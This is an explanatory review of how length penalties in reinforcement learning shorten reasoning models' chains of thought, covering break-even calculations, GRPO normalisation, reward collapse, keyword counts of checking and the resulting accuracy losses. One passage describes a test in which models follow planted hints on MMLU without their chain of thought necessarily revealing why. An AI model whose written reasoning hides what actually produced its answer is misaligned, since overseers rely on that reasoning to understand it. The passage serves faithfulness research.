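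They trained each model with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, using three random seeds for each setting. They then tested the trained models on GSM8K, the harder MATH500 benchmark and the 2024 AIME, and on two sets of questions outside mathematics, one on common sense and one on logical deduction.

With α = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,600, and accuracy fell by 2.2%. With α = 0.2, its responses became 83% shorter on GSM8K and 27% shorter on the AIME, where accuracy fell by 4%. Arora and Zanette think the cuts were larger on easy problems because the original model was more wasteful there, so its correct answers varied more in length. The effect described above, in which only length separates the rollouts on a question the model always gets right, probably contributed too. The version trained with α = 0.4 answered the question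 about 1 + 1 after three sentences of reasoning, while the original wrote more than a page. But the strongest penalty also reduced accuracy the most, and Arora and Zanette suspect that length fell too fast for the model to adapt.

The control runs (α = 0) used the same training with no length penalty, and their responses also got shorter on MATH500 and the AIME. Arora and Zanette traced this to the training software, which divided the loss for each response by its length. When they removed the division, response length no longer changed. So the right baseline for a length penalty is the same training without the penalty, not the model before training. Training can also shorten responses even when the reward doesn't include length.

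### Training without reinforcement learning

A simpler method is to have the model answer each question several times, keep the shortest correct answer and train the model to imitate it. Arora and Zanette did this with 8 answers per question. From 3,200 questions, this gave about 2,200 usable answers for the smaller model and 2,500 for the larger one, presumably because the models answered the rest wrong all 8 times. The training set therefore leaves out many of the hardest questions, where short answers are least likely to be enough.

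Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Arora and Zanette paired the shortest correct answer, as the preferred one, with the longest correct answer. The Kimi Team also preferred the shortest correct answer, but paired it with longer answers that were wrong or at least 1.5 times as long. A model trained on the Kimi Team's pairs can learn to avoid both long answers and wrong ones, and there is no way to tell how much of each it learned.

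Arora and Zanette's reinforcement learning produced more accurate models than either simpler method at the same number of tokens. It also let them adjust the amount of shortening through α, which has no obvious equivalent in the other methods. One likely reason for the higher accuracy is that both simpler methods train on a fixed set of answers from the original model, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling new ones, so errors in the shorter answers can show up during training.

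Models can learn to write shorter chains without training on short answers. In *VeriThinker*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models only to judge whether a given solution is correct. They report that the models then wrote shorter chains because they got better at telling when further reflection was needed.

### What developers have published

The Kimi Team added a length penalty because its model's responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning. The longer responses improved performance but made training and use more expensive, and the team adds that people often dislike overthinking. Because an early penalty could slow learning, the team first trained without one and then applied a constant penalty for the rest of training.

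To make a version that reasons briefly, the team ran another phase of reinforcement learning, starting from the model with the best balance of performance and length. This phase used the same length reward, which compares responses within a group, and sharply reduced the maximum rollout length. A response that overran the limit could lose reward even if it was heading for a right answer. The team also used the imitation and preference methods described above, and averaged the parameters of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one, which requires no training.

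The short-reasoning version of Kimi k1.5 scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.5% for the long-reasoning version. On MATH500, the scores were 94.6% and 96.2%. The gap is much wider on the harder test, as one would expect if hard questions need the extra reasoning. But the short-reasoning model was made using several techniques, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the loss came from the length penalty. The team's description of the method gives neither the weight w nor the reduced maximum length, so readers can't calculate how much reward a correct answer lost for being long.

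According to the same report, the team chose not to score individual reasoning steps, because a step that contains an error can still be valuable if the model recovers from it and reaches the right answer. Rewarding the whole response teaches the model this pattern of trial and error. But a response that contains an error and a recovery is usually longer than one that goes straight to the answer, so the length penalty gives it less reward.

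DeepSeek's published reward for R1-Zero had no term for length, and the model's responses grew longer during training. Outside researchers, including Arora and Zanette, and Hou and colleagues, then trained distilled versions of R1 to write less. Given what Arora and Zanette found at α = 0, a developer may have applied length pressure even if its published reward has no length term. In R1-Zero's case, though, the growing responses suggest that any such pressure was weak.

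Kimi k1.5's training recipe, from January 2025, used two of the four designs at once, so at least one developer has applied length pressure to a large commercial model. Models have changed a great deal since then, and the recipe doesn't establish how developers shorten the reasoning of the models they sell in 2026, or how strong the pressure is.

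## When does a length penalty make a check not worth its cost?

A check uses tokens whether or not it finds an error, so a length penalty counts against it. The penalty is easy to calculate under Arora and Zanette's reward, which gives a wrong answer 0 and a right answer 1 minus a fraction that depends on length. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, apply its formula to a simplified choice between two ways of answering the same question.

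### The break-even condition

Suppose a model is right with probability p if it answers without a check, and with probability p′ if it includes one. From here on, s stands for a response's length score, the value of σ(z) in the reward, and no longer for a standard deviation. The response with the check is longer, so its score s′ is higher than s. The average rewards are:

without the check: p × (1 − αs)

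with the check: p′ × (1 − αs′)

The check therefore pays only if

p′ ÷ p > (1 − αs) ÷ (1 − αs′)

The left side is the factor by which the check multiplies accuracy, and the right side is the factor needed to offset the added length penalty. If α is 0, the right side is 1, and any check that raises accuracy is worthwhile, however long it is. The table uses the scores from the earlier example, 0.27 for a response one standard deviation shorter than average and 0.73 for a response one standard deviation longer.

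| α | Price | Accuracy needed if p is 90% | If p is 60% | If p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.02 | 92.1% | 61.4% | 30.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 94.5% | 63.0% | 31.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 99.7% | 66.5% | 33.2% |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | impossible | 75.6% | 37.8% |

At α = 0.4, a check of this length can't be worth the penalty if the model's accuracy without it, p, is above 79%, even if the check catches every error. Checks have more room to help on harder questions. At α = 0.1, a check that never overturns a right answer has to catch about 45% of the errors if p is 90%, but only about 7% if p is 60%.

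In the earlier example of 100 answers, checks caught half the errors and raised accuracy from 90% to 95%. That gain is just enough to offset the length penalty at α = 0.1 and not enough at 0.2. Kang and colleagues measured smaller gains of 1.4 to 3.5 points from all the reasoning after the first candidate answer. At 90% accuracy and with the same length scores, a gain of 3.5 points outweighs the penalty only if α is below about 0.08, and a gain of 1.4 points only if it is below about 0.03.

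The condition predicts that a strong penalty does the most damage on questions the model usually gets right. Results in an early version of Arora and Zanette's paper fit this. They compare the 7-billion-parameter model trained with α = 0.4 with the control run at α = 0:

| Benchmark | Accuracy at α = 0 | Accuracy at α = 0.4 | Fall in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 82.3% | 92% |
| MATH500 | 92.7% | 83.3% | 49% |
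| AIME 2024 | 53.7% | 51.3% | 16% |

But the AIME has only 30 questions. Responses to GSM8K averaged 106 tokens after training, so the model had probably lost much more than its checks.

### What the calculation leaves out

A check that adds two standard deviations to a response's length is long. At α = 0.4, one that adds a tenth of a standard deviation to an average response has to raise accuracy only from 90% to 91.1% to offset the length penalty. The required gain also depends on how much the lengths vary. If a check takes 500 tokens and the standard deviation is 1,000, it has to raise accuracy from 90% to about 96%. If training narrows the standard deviation to 250, no gain in accuracy can offset the penalty for the same check.

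The calculation also assumes that, on a given question, the model either always checks its answer or never does. If the model checked only doubtful answers, p would be lower for them, so a check would more easily be worth its length. The calculation ignores the extra length that a correction adds.

More seriously, this calculation leaves out the fact that length scores are relative to the other responses in the group. Suppose α is 0.4 and dropping the check lowers accuracy from 90% to 75%. Including the check multiplies accuracy by 1.2, but dropping it multiplies the length factor in the reward by 1.26, so unchecked responses earn more and training makes them more common. Once every response is short, the average length has fallen and the typical length score is back at about 0.5. The average reward was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 when all the responses included the check, and is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 when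 none do. Each short response earned more than the long ones in its group, but the model ended up with lower average reward, and the next cut starts from the lower accuracy.

### Why the accuracy proof does not protect checks

In the idealised setting described in the previous section, Arora and Zanette also prove that their penalty preserves accuracy. If a model sometimes gives a wrong response to a question, moving that response's probability to correct responses raises the model's average reward, because a wrong response earns 0 and a correct one earns more than 0. The model with the highest possible average reward is therefore always right, for any α below 1.

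This result is compatible with the table, where the more accurate strategy can earn less, because the model has different choices in each. The table compares two strategies, each with a fixed chance of error. In the proof, the model can choose any probabilities over the possible responses, so it can give the short correct one every time. A model that does this is 100% accurate without checking, so the proof doesn't show whether checks survive training.

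Its two assumptions also fail on hard problems. A real model does a limited amount of computation per token, so on a hard problem it can't put all its probability on the right answer before working it out. It also uses the same parameters for every question, so training it to be brief on easy questions can make it brief on hard ones too.

Arora and Zanette justify their other assumption, that every question has a correct response available, by arguing that a language model can learn the correct solution given enough data. But the model learns only from the responses it samples during training. When they sampled 8 answers per question, between a fifth and a third of the questions had no usable correct answer. The model learns nothing from those questions, while training on the easy ones still teaches it to be brief.

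Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, a study from NVIDIA, show how much the mix of training questions affects response length. They trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with a hard limit of 4,000 tokens. Early in training, all 16 rollouts scored 0 on about half the questions, mostly because they overran the limit. Later, all 16 were right on close to 40% of questions, and response length settled at around 2,000 tokens. When they replaced both kinds of question in each batch with others, responses first became shorter and then grew back towards the limit. In the proof, by contrast, the model's behaviour on each question is independent of the other questions.

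*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* analyses a restricted set of strategies, which is closer to a real model's situation, and argues that a small penalty per token can shorten reasoning while keeping it accurate. The break-even condition is consistent with this when α is small enough, since the price of a check falls towards 1 as α falls towards 0. How small α has to be depends on how much the check helps.

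### How normalisation raises the price

The table assumes that the pressure for brevity is proportional to α. As the previous section explained, this isn't true of standard GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels α when every rollout is right. *LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for length rewards in general. α also cancels when every rollout is wrong, if the reward scores the length of wrong answers too.

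Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make training discourage even a perfect check. Suppose that 8 of 16 rollouts include a check and are always right, while the other 8 skip it and are right 90% of the time. Let α be very small but not zero. In about 43% of such groups, all 8 unchecked answers happen to be right. The rollouts then differ only in length, so each unchecked one gets an advantage of +1 and each checked one −1, a gap of 2. In the other 57%, at least one unchecked answer is wrong and the checked rollouts have the higher advantage, but only by about 0.6 on average. Over many groups, the unchecked rollouts have the higher average advantage, so training would make the check less common even though it raises accuracy from 90% to 100%. Without the division, training would favor the same check at any α below about 0.2.

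For this reason, researchers have proposed limits on the length penalty. *SmartThinker* (2026) calculates the largest length coefficient that does not make any correct rollout less probable in training. This limit is proportional to the share of wrong rollouts in the group, so it falls to zero when every rollout in the group is right. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) argues that protecting every correct response is too strict. If 15 of 16 rollouts are right, some correct rollouts that are longer than average may inevitably get negative advantages, so the method protects only a correct response of average length.

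### Reward collapse

Training with a length reward sometimes goes well at first, but then length and accuracy both drop sharply, which researchers call reward collapse. To find its cause, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems using standard GRPO, with 16 rollouts per question and 1,200 steps. Right answers earned a bonus for being short. Some runs also had a length term for wrong answers, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and mean response length in tokens for four of the five runs.

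| Step | Right answers only, first run | Right answers only, second run | Wrong answers too, weight 0.01 | Wrong answers too, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

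All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed. Lee and colleagues conclude that the term causes collapse because it constantly pushes wrong answers to be shorter, and because GRPO's division makes the advantages grow without limit as lengths become similar.

The collapses are clear, but the explanation for them has problems. Training with only the reward for right answers also collapsed in one of two runs, so three collapses in three runs with the extra term are weak evidence that the term caused them. The formula printed for these runs also gives a long wrong answer slightly more reward than a short wrong one, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The advantages also can't grow without limit. Lee and colleagues' derivation shows that in a group of two they are always +1 and −1, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also finds that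 with two responses the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed √15, about 3.9. However, the division keeps the advantages at full size as differences in length shrink, so the pressure to be brief doesn't fade as responses become similar in length.

The break-even condition can't explain a collapse by itself, because it assumes that training moves towards higher reward. In the runs that rewarded only right answers, the reward for a right answer was about 1 + 0.3 × (1 − n ÷ 8,192), leaving out a separate format reward. Estimated roughly from the MATH500 results, the average reward rose from about 0.97 to 1.03 in the stable run and fell to about 0.76 in the collapsed one. The collapsed model lost far more accuracy than its shorter answers made up for in reward, which points to a fault in the training process.

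Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their hard limit. When they divided by the standard deviation of each group, as GRPO does, accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept falling. When they divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up around 3% higher at a similar length. With two further changes to training, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,230 tokens on the AIME, down from 13,241, and scored 55.6%, up from 55.4%.

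### What charging for computation favours

The general argument behind these results is that penalising computation favours strategies that use less of it. If a model can get most answers right by recognising a familiar type of question, the penalty can make recognition earn more reward than working the answer out and checking it, even when working it out and checking would be right more often.

For a given length penalty, the break-even condition determines how much accuracy a model can lose by dropping a check before its reward falls. As the penalty increases, checks on easy questions are the first to stop raising the reward. At α = 0.4, the model gets a higher reward by dropping a long check even if its accuracy falls by a fifth.

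The condition doesn't determine how a model will save the tokens. The model could drop the check, or it could write the same check in fewer words, which lowers s′ and leaves p′ unchanged. In the trace from the first section, "398 ÷ 17 leaves 7, so no" could replace all of step 3. Training could also make the first attempt more reliable, which raises p and leaves fewer errors for the check to correct. All three changes shorten responses, and the last two don't reduce accuracy. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the checks in a model's chains of thought before and after training.

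## Do checking and backtracking disappear from shortened chains of thought?

Checking and backtracking become rarer but do not disappear. In studies that count the words associated with them, the counts per answer fall by about 60 to 75%, mostly because the answers are shorter.

### Counts before and after a length penalty

Arora and Zanette counted keywords that signal verification, backtracking and exploration in their 7-billion-parameter model's answers to MATH500. The table compares the original model with the version trained at α = 0.4, the strongest penalty. The rates are not in their paper. They are the counts divided by the average response length, which fell from 4,086 tokens to 1,678.

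| Behaviour | Per answer, original | Per answer, α = 0.4 | Per 1,000 tokens, original | Per 1,000 tokens, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 4.6 | 1.2 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Backtracking | 19.1 | 6.4 | 4.67 | 3.81 |
| Exploration | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.54 | 1.25 |

As α rises from 0 to 0.4, the length falls steadily from 3,416 tokens to 2,976, 2,568, 2,121 and 1,678, but the counts do not fall steadily at the settings in between. Comparing the two ends is therefore more reliable than comparing neighbouring settings, but it exaggerates the effect of the penalty, because training at α = 0 produced more than a quarter of the shortening.

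Shorter chains of thought usually contain less backtracking anyway, so the drop from 19.1 to 6.4 doesn't by itself show that training targeted it. If training had deleted only padding, the counts would not have changed. If it had deleted all kinds of text equally, the counts would have fallen by 59%, as the length did.

| Behaviour | Only padding deleted | All text cut equally | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
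| Verification | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 19.1 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Exploration | 6.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

All three counts are far from the first case and somewhat below the second. Training clearly removed many of these passages, and it cut verification at a higher rate than the rest of the text. Cutting all the text at the same rate would account for about 80% of the fall in verification and nearly 90% of the fall in backtracking.

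The small remaining drop in the rate of backtracking may not reflect a change in the reasoning. Response length includes the solution that the model writes after its chain of thought, and the model has little reason to backtrack in that solution. If the solution took 300 tokens both before and after training, the rate of backtracking within the chain of thought would have fallen by only 8%, compared with 18% for the whole response. The rate of verification would still have fallen by 28%. Arora and Zanette may also have counted keywords in different responses from those used for the average lengths, so small differences in rate don't mean much.

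The number of checks per 1,000 tokens can also be misleading. Suppose a solution needs ten intermediate results, and training halves the words around each one. If the model still checks at the same rate per token, it makes half as many checks for the same ten results. A steady rate therefore shows that training did not cut checks more than other text, but the model may still check its work less.

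An average of 1.2 verifications per answer also doesn't show how many answers have none. If the keywords were scattered at random among answers, about 1% of answers would have no verification at an average of 4.6, and about 30% at an average of 1.2. Keywords probably cluster in difficult answers, which would raise both percentages. The share of answers with no verification matters because the first check of an answer is usually more useful than the third.

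### Why "wait" becomes rarer during training

In early 2026, two researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, spent about two weeks repeating the experiment on newer models. They used the same reward as Arora and Zanette, also without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and about 2,400 of the same mathematics problems, with eight responses to each problem at every step. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B at α = 0.4, with α = 0 as the control. For Qwen3-4B, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They made their most compressed model by training Qwen3-4B for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6. The shortest responses they reached were about 15% of the original length. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up in a rough test with one answer per problem.

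One study measured backtracking by how often the word "wait" appears per token, after finding that "wait" accounted for most of the matches from a longer list of phrases. This rate does not automatically fall when responses get shorter, but it still fell during training with the length penalty.

To find out why, they compared the longest and shortest correct responses to each training question. On average, the longest had more "wait" per token, so a reward that favours the shorter of two correct responses also favours the one with less backtracking per token. Training then makes every token in that response more probable, which makes "wait" less likely where the model might have written it.

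Short correct responses contain few checks partly because of a selection effect. A correct response is often short because the first attempt succeeded and needed few checks, and long because the model made an error and recovered from it. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model had nothing to correct or skipped a check and was lucky, so both cases train the model to write "wait" less. Wrong answers earn 0, which limits this pressure, but only on questions where skipping the check leads to errors often enough to show up among eight responses.

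### Short answers that say "wait" more often

The same researchers also counted "wait" in answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Each question included a hint pointing to one of the options, which they had added to test whether a chain of thought reveals what produced the answer. They looked only at responses in which the model had switched to the hinted option.

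Here the overall rate of "wait" was about the same at α = 0.4 as at α = 0. But among responses of similar length, the short ones from the penalised Qwen3-4B contained "wait" more often than the short ones from the control or the original model. Both results can hold because the penalty also changes how much of the text is in short responses, as the invented figures below show.

| Model | Share of tokens in short responses | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, short responses | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, long responses | Overall rate |
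|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 25% | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| With penalty | 50% | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In this example, the penalised model uses "wait" three times as often in short responses as the unpenalised model does, yet its overall rate is unchanged because more of its text is now in short responses, where the word is rarer. This kind of mismatch between groups and totals is called Simpson's paradox, and the researchers think it explains their results.

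They did not settle on a reason for the higher rate in short responses. One likely reason is that the two models write short responses to different questions. An unpenalised model does so mostly for questions it finds easy. A penalised model also does so for questions where it used to write a long response and change its mind several times, and some of those changes of mind remain in the shorter version. If so, the penalised model has compressed part of its backtracking instead of dropping it.

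But the evidence for this is thin. A model that has just read a hint may write "wait" because it is wavering between its own answer and the hinted one, not because it is checking a calculation. Some responses in the study did go back and forth like this. The result also comes from one small model on questions unlike those it trained on, so it mainly shows that one overall rate can hide opposite changes in short and long responses.

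### Counts under a different penalty

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its length penalty during training. A wrong answer earns −1. A right answer earns +1, minus a penalty proportional to how far it exceeds a target length, with no bonus for being shorter. The penalty gets stronger when the average response is longer than the target and weaker when it is shorter. *LEASH* also limits every reward to between −1 and 1, so a long wrong answer scores the same as a short one.

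They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with a target of 4,000 tokens, and counted keywords at six points in training. At each point, the model answered every 2024 and 2025 AIME question 16 times. The "rethink" group includes "wait", "double-check", "recheck", "reconsider" and similar words, and the "plan" group includes "first", "second" and "step". The rates in the table are calculated from their counts and average lengths.

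| Average length (tokens) | Rethink words per answer | Rethink words per 1,000 tokens | Plan words per answer | Plan words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,900 | 9.38 | 0.56 | 30.53 | 1.81 |
| 14,100 | 7.71 | 0.55 | 19.41 | 1.38 |
| 9,700 | 5.06 | 0.52 | 14.89 | 1.54 |
| 7,200 | 3.62 | 0.50 | 12.17 | 1.69 |
| 7,000 | 3.68 | 0.53 | 9.74 | 1.39 |
| 6,200 | 3.69 | 0.60 | 9.16 | 1.48 |

Rethink words fell by 61% per answer, while length fell by 63%. The number of rethink words relative to length dipped slightly, then returned to a little above where it started. In this experiment, the model cut its checking language about as much as everything else. A third group of words, such as "so" and "therefore", followed the same pattern, falling from 63.5 to 26.0 per answer.

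Li and colleagues interpret the small rise at the end, from 3.62 to 3.69 words per answer, as a sign that the model brought back some reflection to keep its ability to correct itself, but the rise is too small to support that. They also conclude that training removed redundant reflection and kept the necessary kind, but they did not test which of the original checks were necessary. The original model was right on only about 27% of these questions, so most of the text they counted came from failed attempts. In a failed attempt, "recheck" may mean that the model was close to finding its error, or that it was repeating itself without making progress.

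The rate held steady with Li and colleagues' penalty but fell in the two experiments with Arora and Zanette's reward. This may be because Li and colleagues' penalty stops once a response fits the target. Nearly all responses to the training questions eventually did, and the strength of the penalty fell to about zero. Arora and Zanette's reward always favours the shorter of two correct answers. But the studies also differ in model, benchmark and keyword list, so the form of the penalty may not have contributed to the difference.

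The choice of keywords alone can greatly change the measured rate of backtracking. Arora and Zanette's figures work out to 4.67 backtracks per 1,000 tokens for the original 7-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues' figures work out to 0.56 rethink words per 1,000 tokens for a smaller model that DeepSeek distilled in the same way, even though their list includes "wait". The models and questions differ, but much of this more than eightfold gap probably comes from how each study matched and counted words. Rates can therefore be compared within a study but not between studies.

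### What a keyword count leaves out

Arora and Zanette printed their original model's long answer to 1 + 1, which contains "wait" twice. The first "wait" introduces a picture of two blocks and the second a remark about the Python language. The model had already reached 2 and never abandoned it, so a program that counts "wait" as backtracking would record two backtracks that did not happen. The version trained at α = 0.4 answers the same question without using the word, so the count falls from two to zero even though no backtracking was lost.

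Labelling each step with a language model avoids some of these mistakes, because the labeller can take the context into account. In the labelled steps of Hou and colleagues' February puzzle, described earlier, checking took about half of the original model's 2,000 tokens and less than a quarter of the trained model's 1,400. Those shares suggest that checking shrank proportionally more than the rest of the chain, but they come from one question that Hou and colleagues chose as an illustration.

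Even with perfect labels, we could not tell whether a deleted check would have caught an error. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the model got 90 right at first, checked each answer three times and corrected 5 errors, always on the first check. Suppose efficiency training removes 200 of the 300 checks, a two-thirds drop like the one in Arora and Zanette's backtracking count. The effect on accuracy depends on which checks it removes.

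| The 100 checks that remain | Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One check on every answer | 5 | 95% |
| Three checks on a random third of the answers, none on the rest | About 1.7 | About 91.7% |

The two models would have identical counts and, if their answers were equally long, identical rates, even though training removed only waste from the first model and two thirds of the corrections from the second.

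Khullar and Panda conclude in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently* that backtracking can help a model reach the correct answer, but that a chain of thought does not accurately reflect the minimum computation a problem needs, since it can be compressed or restructured. A falling count of backtracking steps could therefore mean that the model has lost useful corrections or that it has dropped unnecessary steps. Kang and colleagues' method of comparing successive candidate answers could help distinguish these explanations if researchers used it before and after efficiency training to measure the share of wrong first answers that the model goes on to correct.

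Counts also miss checks that a model makes without the usual words, as the Countdown model did in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, which had no length penalty. Length pressure adds an incentive to drop phrases like "wait, let me double-check that," which use tokens without doing any of the arithmetic.

A model might do some checking without writing it down. It may detect an inconsistency inside its network and simply write the right number, and neither keywords nor labels can detect this. Zhao and colleagues also found written checks that had almost no influence on the answer. Deleting those would lower the number of checks counted without weakening the model.

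A check can also become less thorough without any change in its wording. When the MATS researchers asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, the penalised version sometimes judged whole paragraphs, while the original had gone word by word. The penalised version took this approach from the start of its reasoning, so the change did not involve removing a "wait".

Researchers can test for checking with less reliance on wording by planting an error in a chain of thought and letting the model continue. If the shortened model corrects planted errors as often as the original, its checking has survived in some form, whatever words it uses. If it corrects fewer, it has lost some of its ability or inclination to check, even if it writes "wait" as often as before.

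## What does a model lose when it checks less?

For small models, a moderate length penalty usually lowers accuracy by a few points, and a strong one can lower it by ten or more. Missing checks explain only part of the drop, because the penalty also removes calculations and intermediate steps. When Long and colleagues blocked only the rechecks, their models' accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

### Accuracy on easy and hard problems

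As described earlier, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model saved far more tokens on easy problems than on hard ones. An early version of their paper, whose figures differ slightly from those given earlier, shows what this cost in accuracy at α = 0.2:

| Benchmark | Fall in length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers per 1,000, before | Wrong answers per 1,000, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
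| GSM8K | 85% | 92.6% | 88.9% | 74 | 111 |
| MATH500 | 51% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 67 | 117 |
| AIME 2024 | 30% | 55.7% | 53.3% | 443 | 467 |

The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.7 points, so it made 50% more mistakes. It made 75% more on MATH500 but only 5% more on the AIME. This pattern fits the break-even condition, under which a check stops being worth its length first on questions the model usually gets right. The AIME figure is the least certain because the test has so few questions.

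On the easiest problems, training can remove nearly all the reasoning. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same two distilled models with a different length reward. After training, 26 of 1,319 responses on GSM8K still had a separate thinking section before the solution, compared with 162 of 500 on MATH500 and all 30 on the AIME. In a sample GSM8K answer of 54 tokens, the model adds two people's earnings, subtracts the sum from their target and stops. The extra mistakes on GSM8K therefore come mostly from answering with only a few lines of working, and dropped checks are only one part of that.

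### From cutting waste to underthinking

The first cuts in length reduce accuracy much less than later ones. On MATH500, Ling and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.1 points when training removed about 2,200 of its 4,100 tokens. A stronger penalty removed another 540 tokens, and accuracy fell a further 2.8 points. The strongest removed 550 more, and accuracy fell 9.6 points.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Implicit Compression Regularization*. They trained models with two kinds of length penalty, each at three strengths, and measured the correlation between length and correctness among responses to the same question. Early in training the correlation was negative, meaning shorter responses were more often right. As training continued, the correlation moved towards zero and accuracy fell. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster, but they also reduced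 accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

Wang and colleagues define a negative correlation as overthinking and a positive one as underthinking. In their account, a length penalty first removes redundant text, then moves the model towards underthinking as the redundancy runs out, because writing less is easier to learn than being right more often.

The general picture is plausible, but the correlation between length and correctness is a poor guide to which cuts are safe. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. In five cases its first attempt is right and it stops after 1,000 tokens. In the other three its first attempt is wrong, and it keeps checking until it reaches 3,000 tokens, which corrects one of them. Six of the eight answers are right, and the correlation is about −0.75, which counts as overthinking. If training removes the checks, only five answers are right, but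 all eight are about 1,000 tokens long, so the correlation is close to zero.

A negative correlation can therefore arise because the model writes more when it has difficulty with a problem. If the correlation moves towards zero, the model may even have stopped making corrections. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was already falling while the correlation was approaching zero but had not passed it, so the damage began before the model met their definition of underthinking. They acknowledge that the measure is an average over a batch and can't show whether a particular response or step is redundant.

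### When hard problems lose the most

Wang and colleagues also found the opposite pattern to Arora and Zanette's, with the largest losses on the hardest problems. The table compares three models that they trained both with a length reward like the Kimi Team's and with no length reward.

| Model | Benchmark | Tokens without penalty | Tokens with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
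|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 915 | 437 | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 8,636 | 4,444 | 61.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 1,018 | 513 | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 8,825 | 6,282 | 66.4% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1,185 | 596 | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 10,119 | 8,559 | 47.7% | 46.0% |

The penalty roughly halved the length on GSM8K in all three models, and accuracy fell by one to three points. On the AIME, it cut the length by 49%, 29% and 15%, and accuracy fell by 18, 12 and 2 points respectively. The loss on hard problems therefore depends on how much the learned brevity carries over to them. The break-even condition can't predict this because it treats each question separately.

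Wang and colleagues used GRPO, including its division by the standard deviation, which the Kimi Team's own algorithm omits. These results may therefore overstate the Kimi reward's effect in its original setting.

Outside mathematics, the losses were smaller. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, Qwen3-4B lost about 1 point with the penalty. On SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, it lost 3.8 points while writing 69% less.

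### A case where reasoning was not worth its price

The most dramatic loss comes from a model with very little to cut. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, trained Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, with a penalty for every token:

reward = c − 0.005 × n

As before, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the length. After 50 training steps, the results were:

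| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78 | 29 | 53.9% | 35.6% |
| GSM-Hard | 97 | 40 | 15.3% | 8.1% |
| MultiArith | 41 | 18 | 97.8% | 83.9% |
| SVAMP | 40 | 17 | 64.3% | 54.3% |

Xie and colleagues had first trained the model on short worked solutions, so its reasoning on GSM8K averaged only 78 tokens, a few sentences of arithmetic. It contained few repeated checks to remove, so most of what disappeared must have been the calculation itself.

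The reward also made this outcome likely. At 0.005 per token, the length penalty reduced the reward for the original chain of thought by 0.39. Another version of the model, which Xie and colleagues trained to answer without reasoning, scored 21.2% on GSM8K, so the full chain of thought raised accuracy by about 33 points. That added 0.33 to the reward, which was less than the penalty. Unlike in the reward collapse described earlier, the average reward rose during training while accuracy fell throughout. Estimated from the GSM8K test results, the reward was 0.15 at the start, 0.17 after 30 steps and 0.21 after 50.

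The penalty also applied to wrong answers, so a wrong answer of 20 tokens earned 0.29 more than a wrong answer of 78 tokens. Arora and Zanette's reward would give both 0. Xie and colleagues report one penalty strength for this experiment, which they used as a comparison for their own method of compressing reasoning. The experiment shows how badly a length penalty can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about models that write thousands of tokens and check their answers repeatedly.

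### Why accuracy sometimes holds or rises

Other experiments found no loss of accuracy. At one penalty strength, Ling and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote less on all three benchmarks, while its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.2% on GSM8K, from 82.9% to 85.1% on MATH500 and from 27.7% to 33.3% on the AIME.

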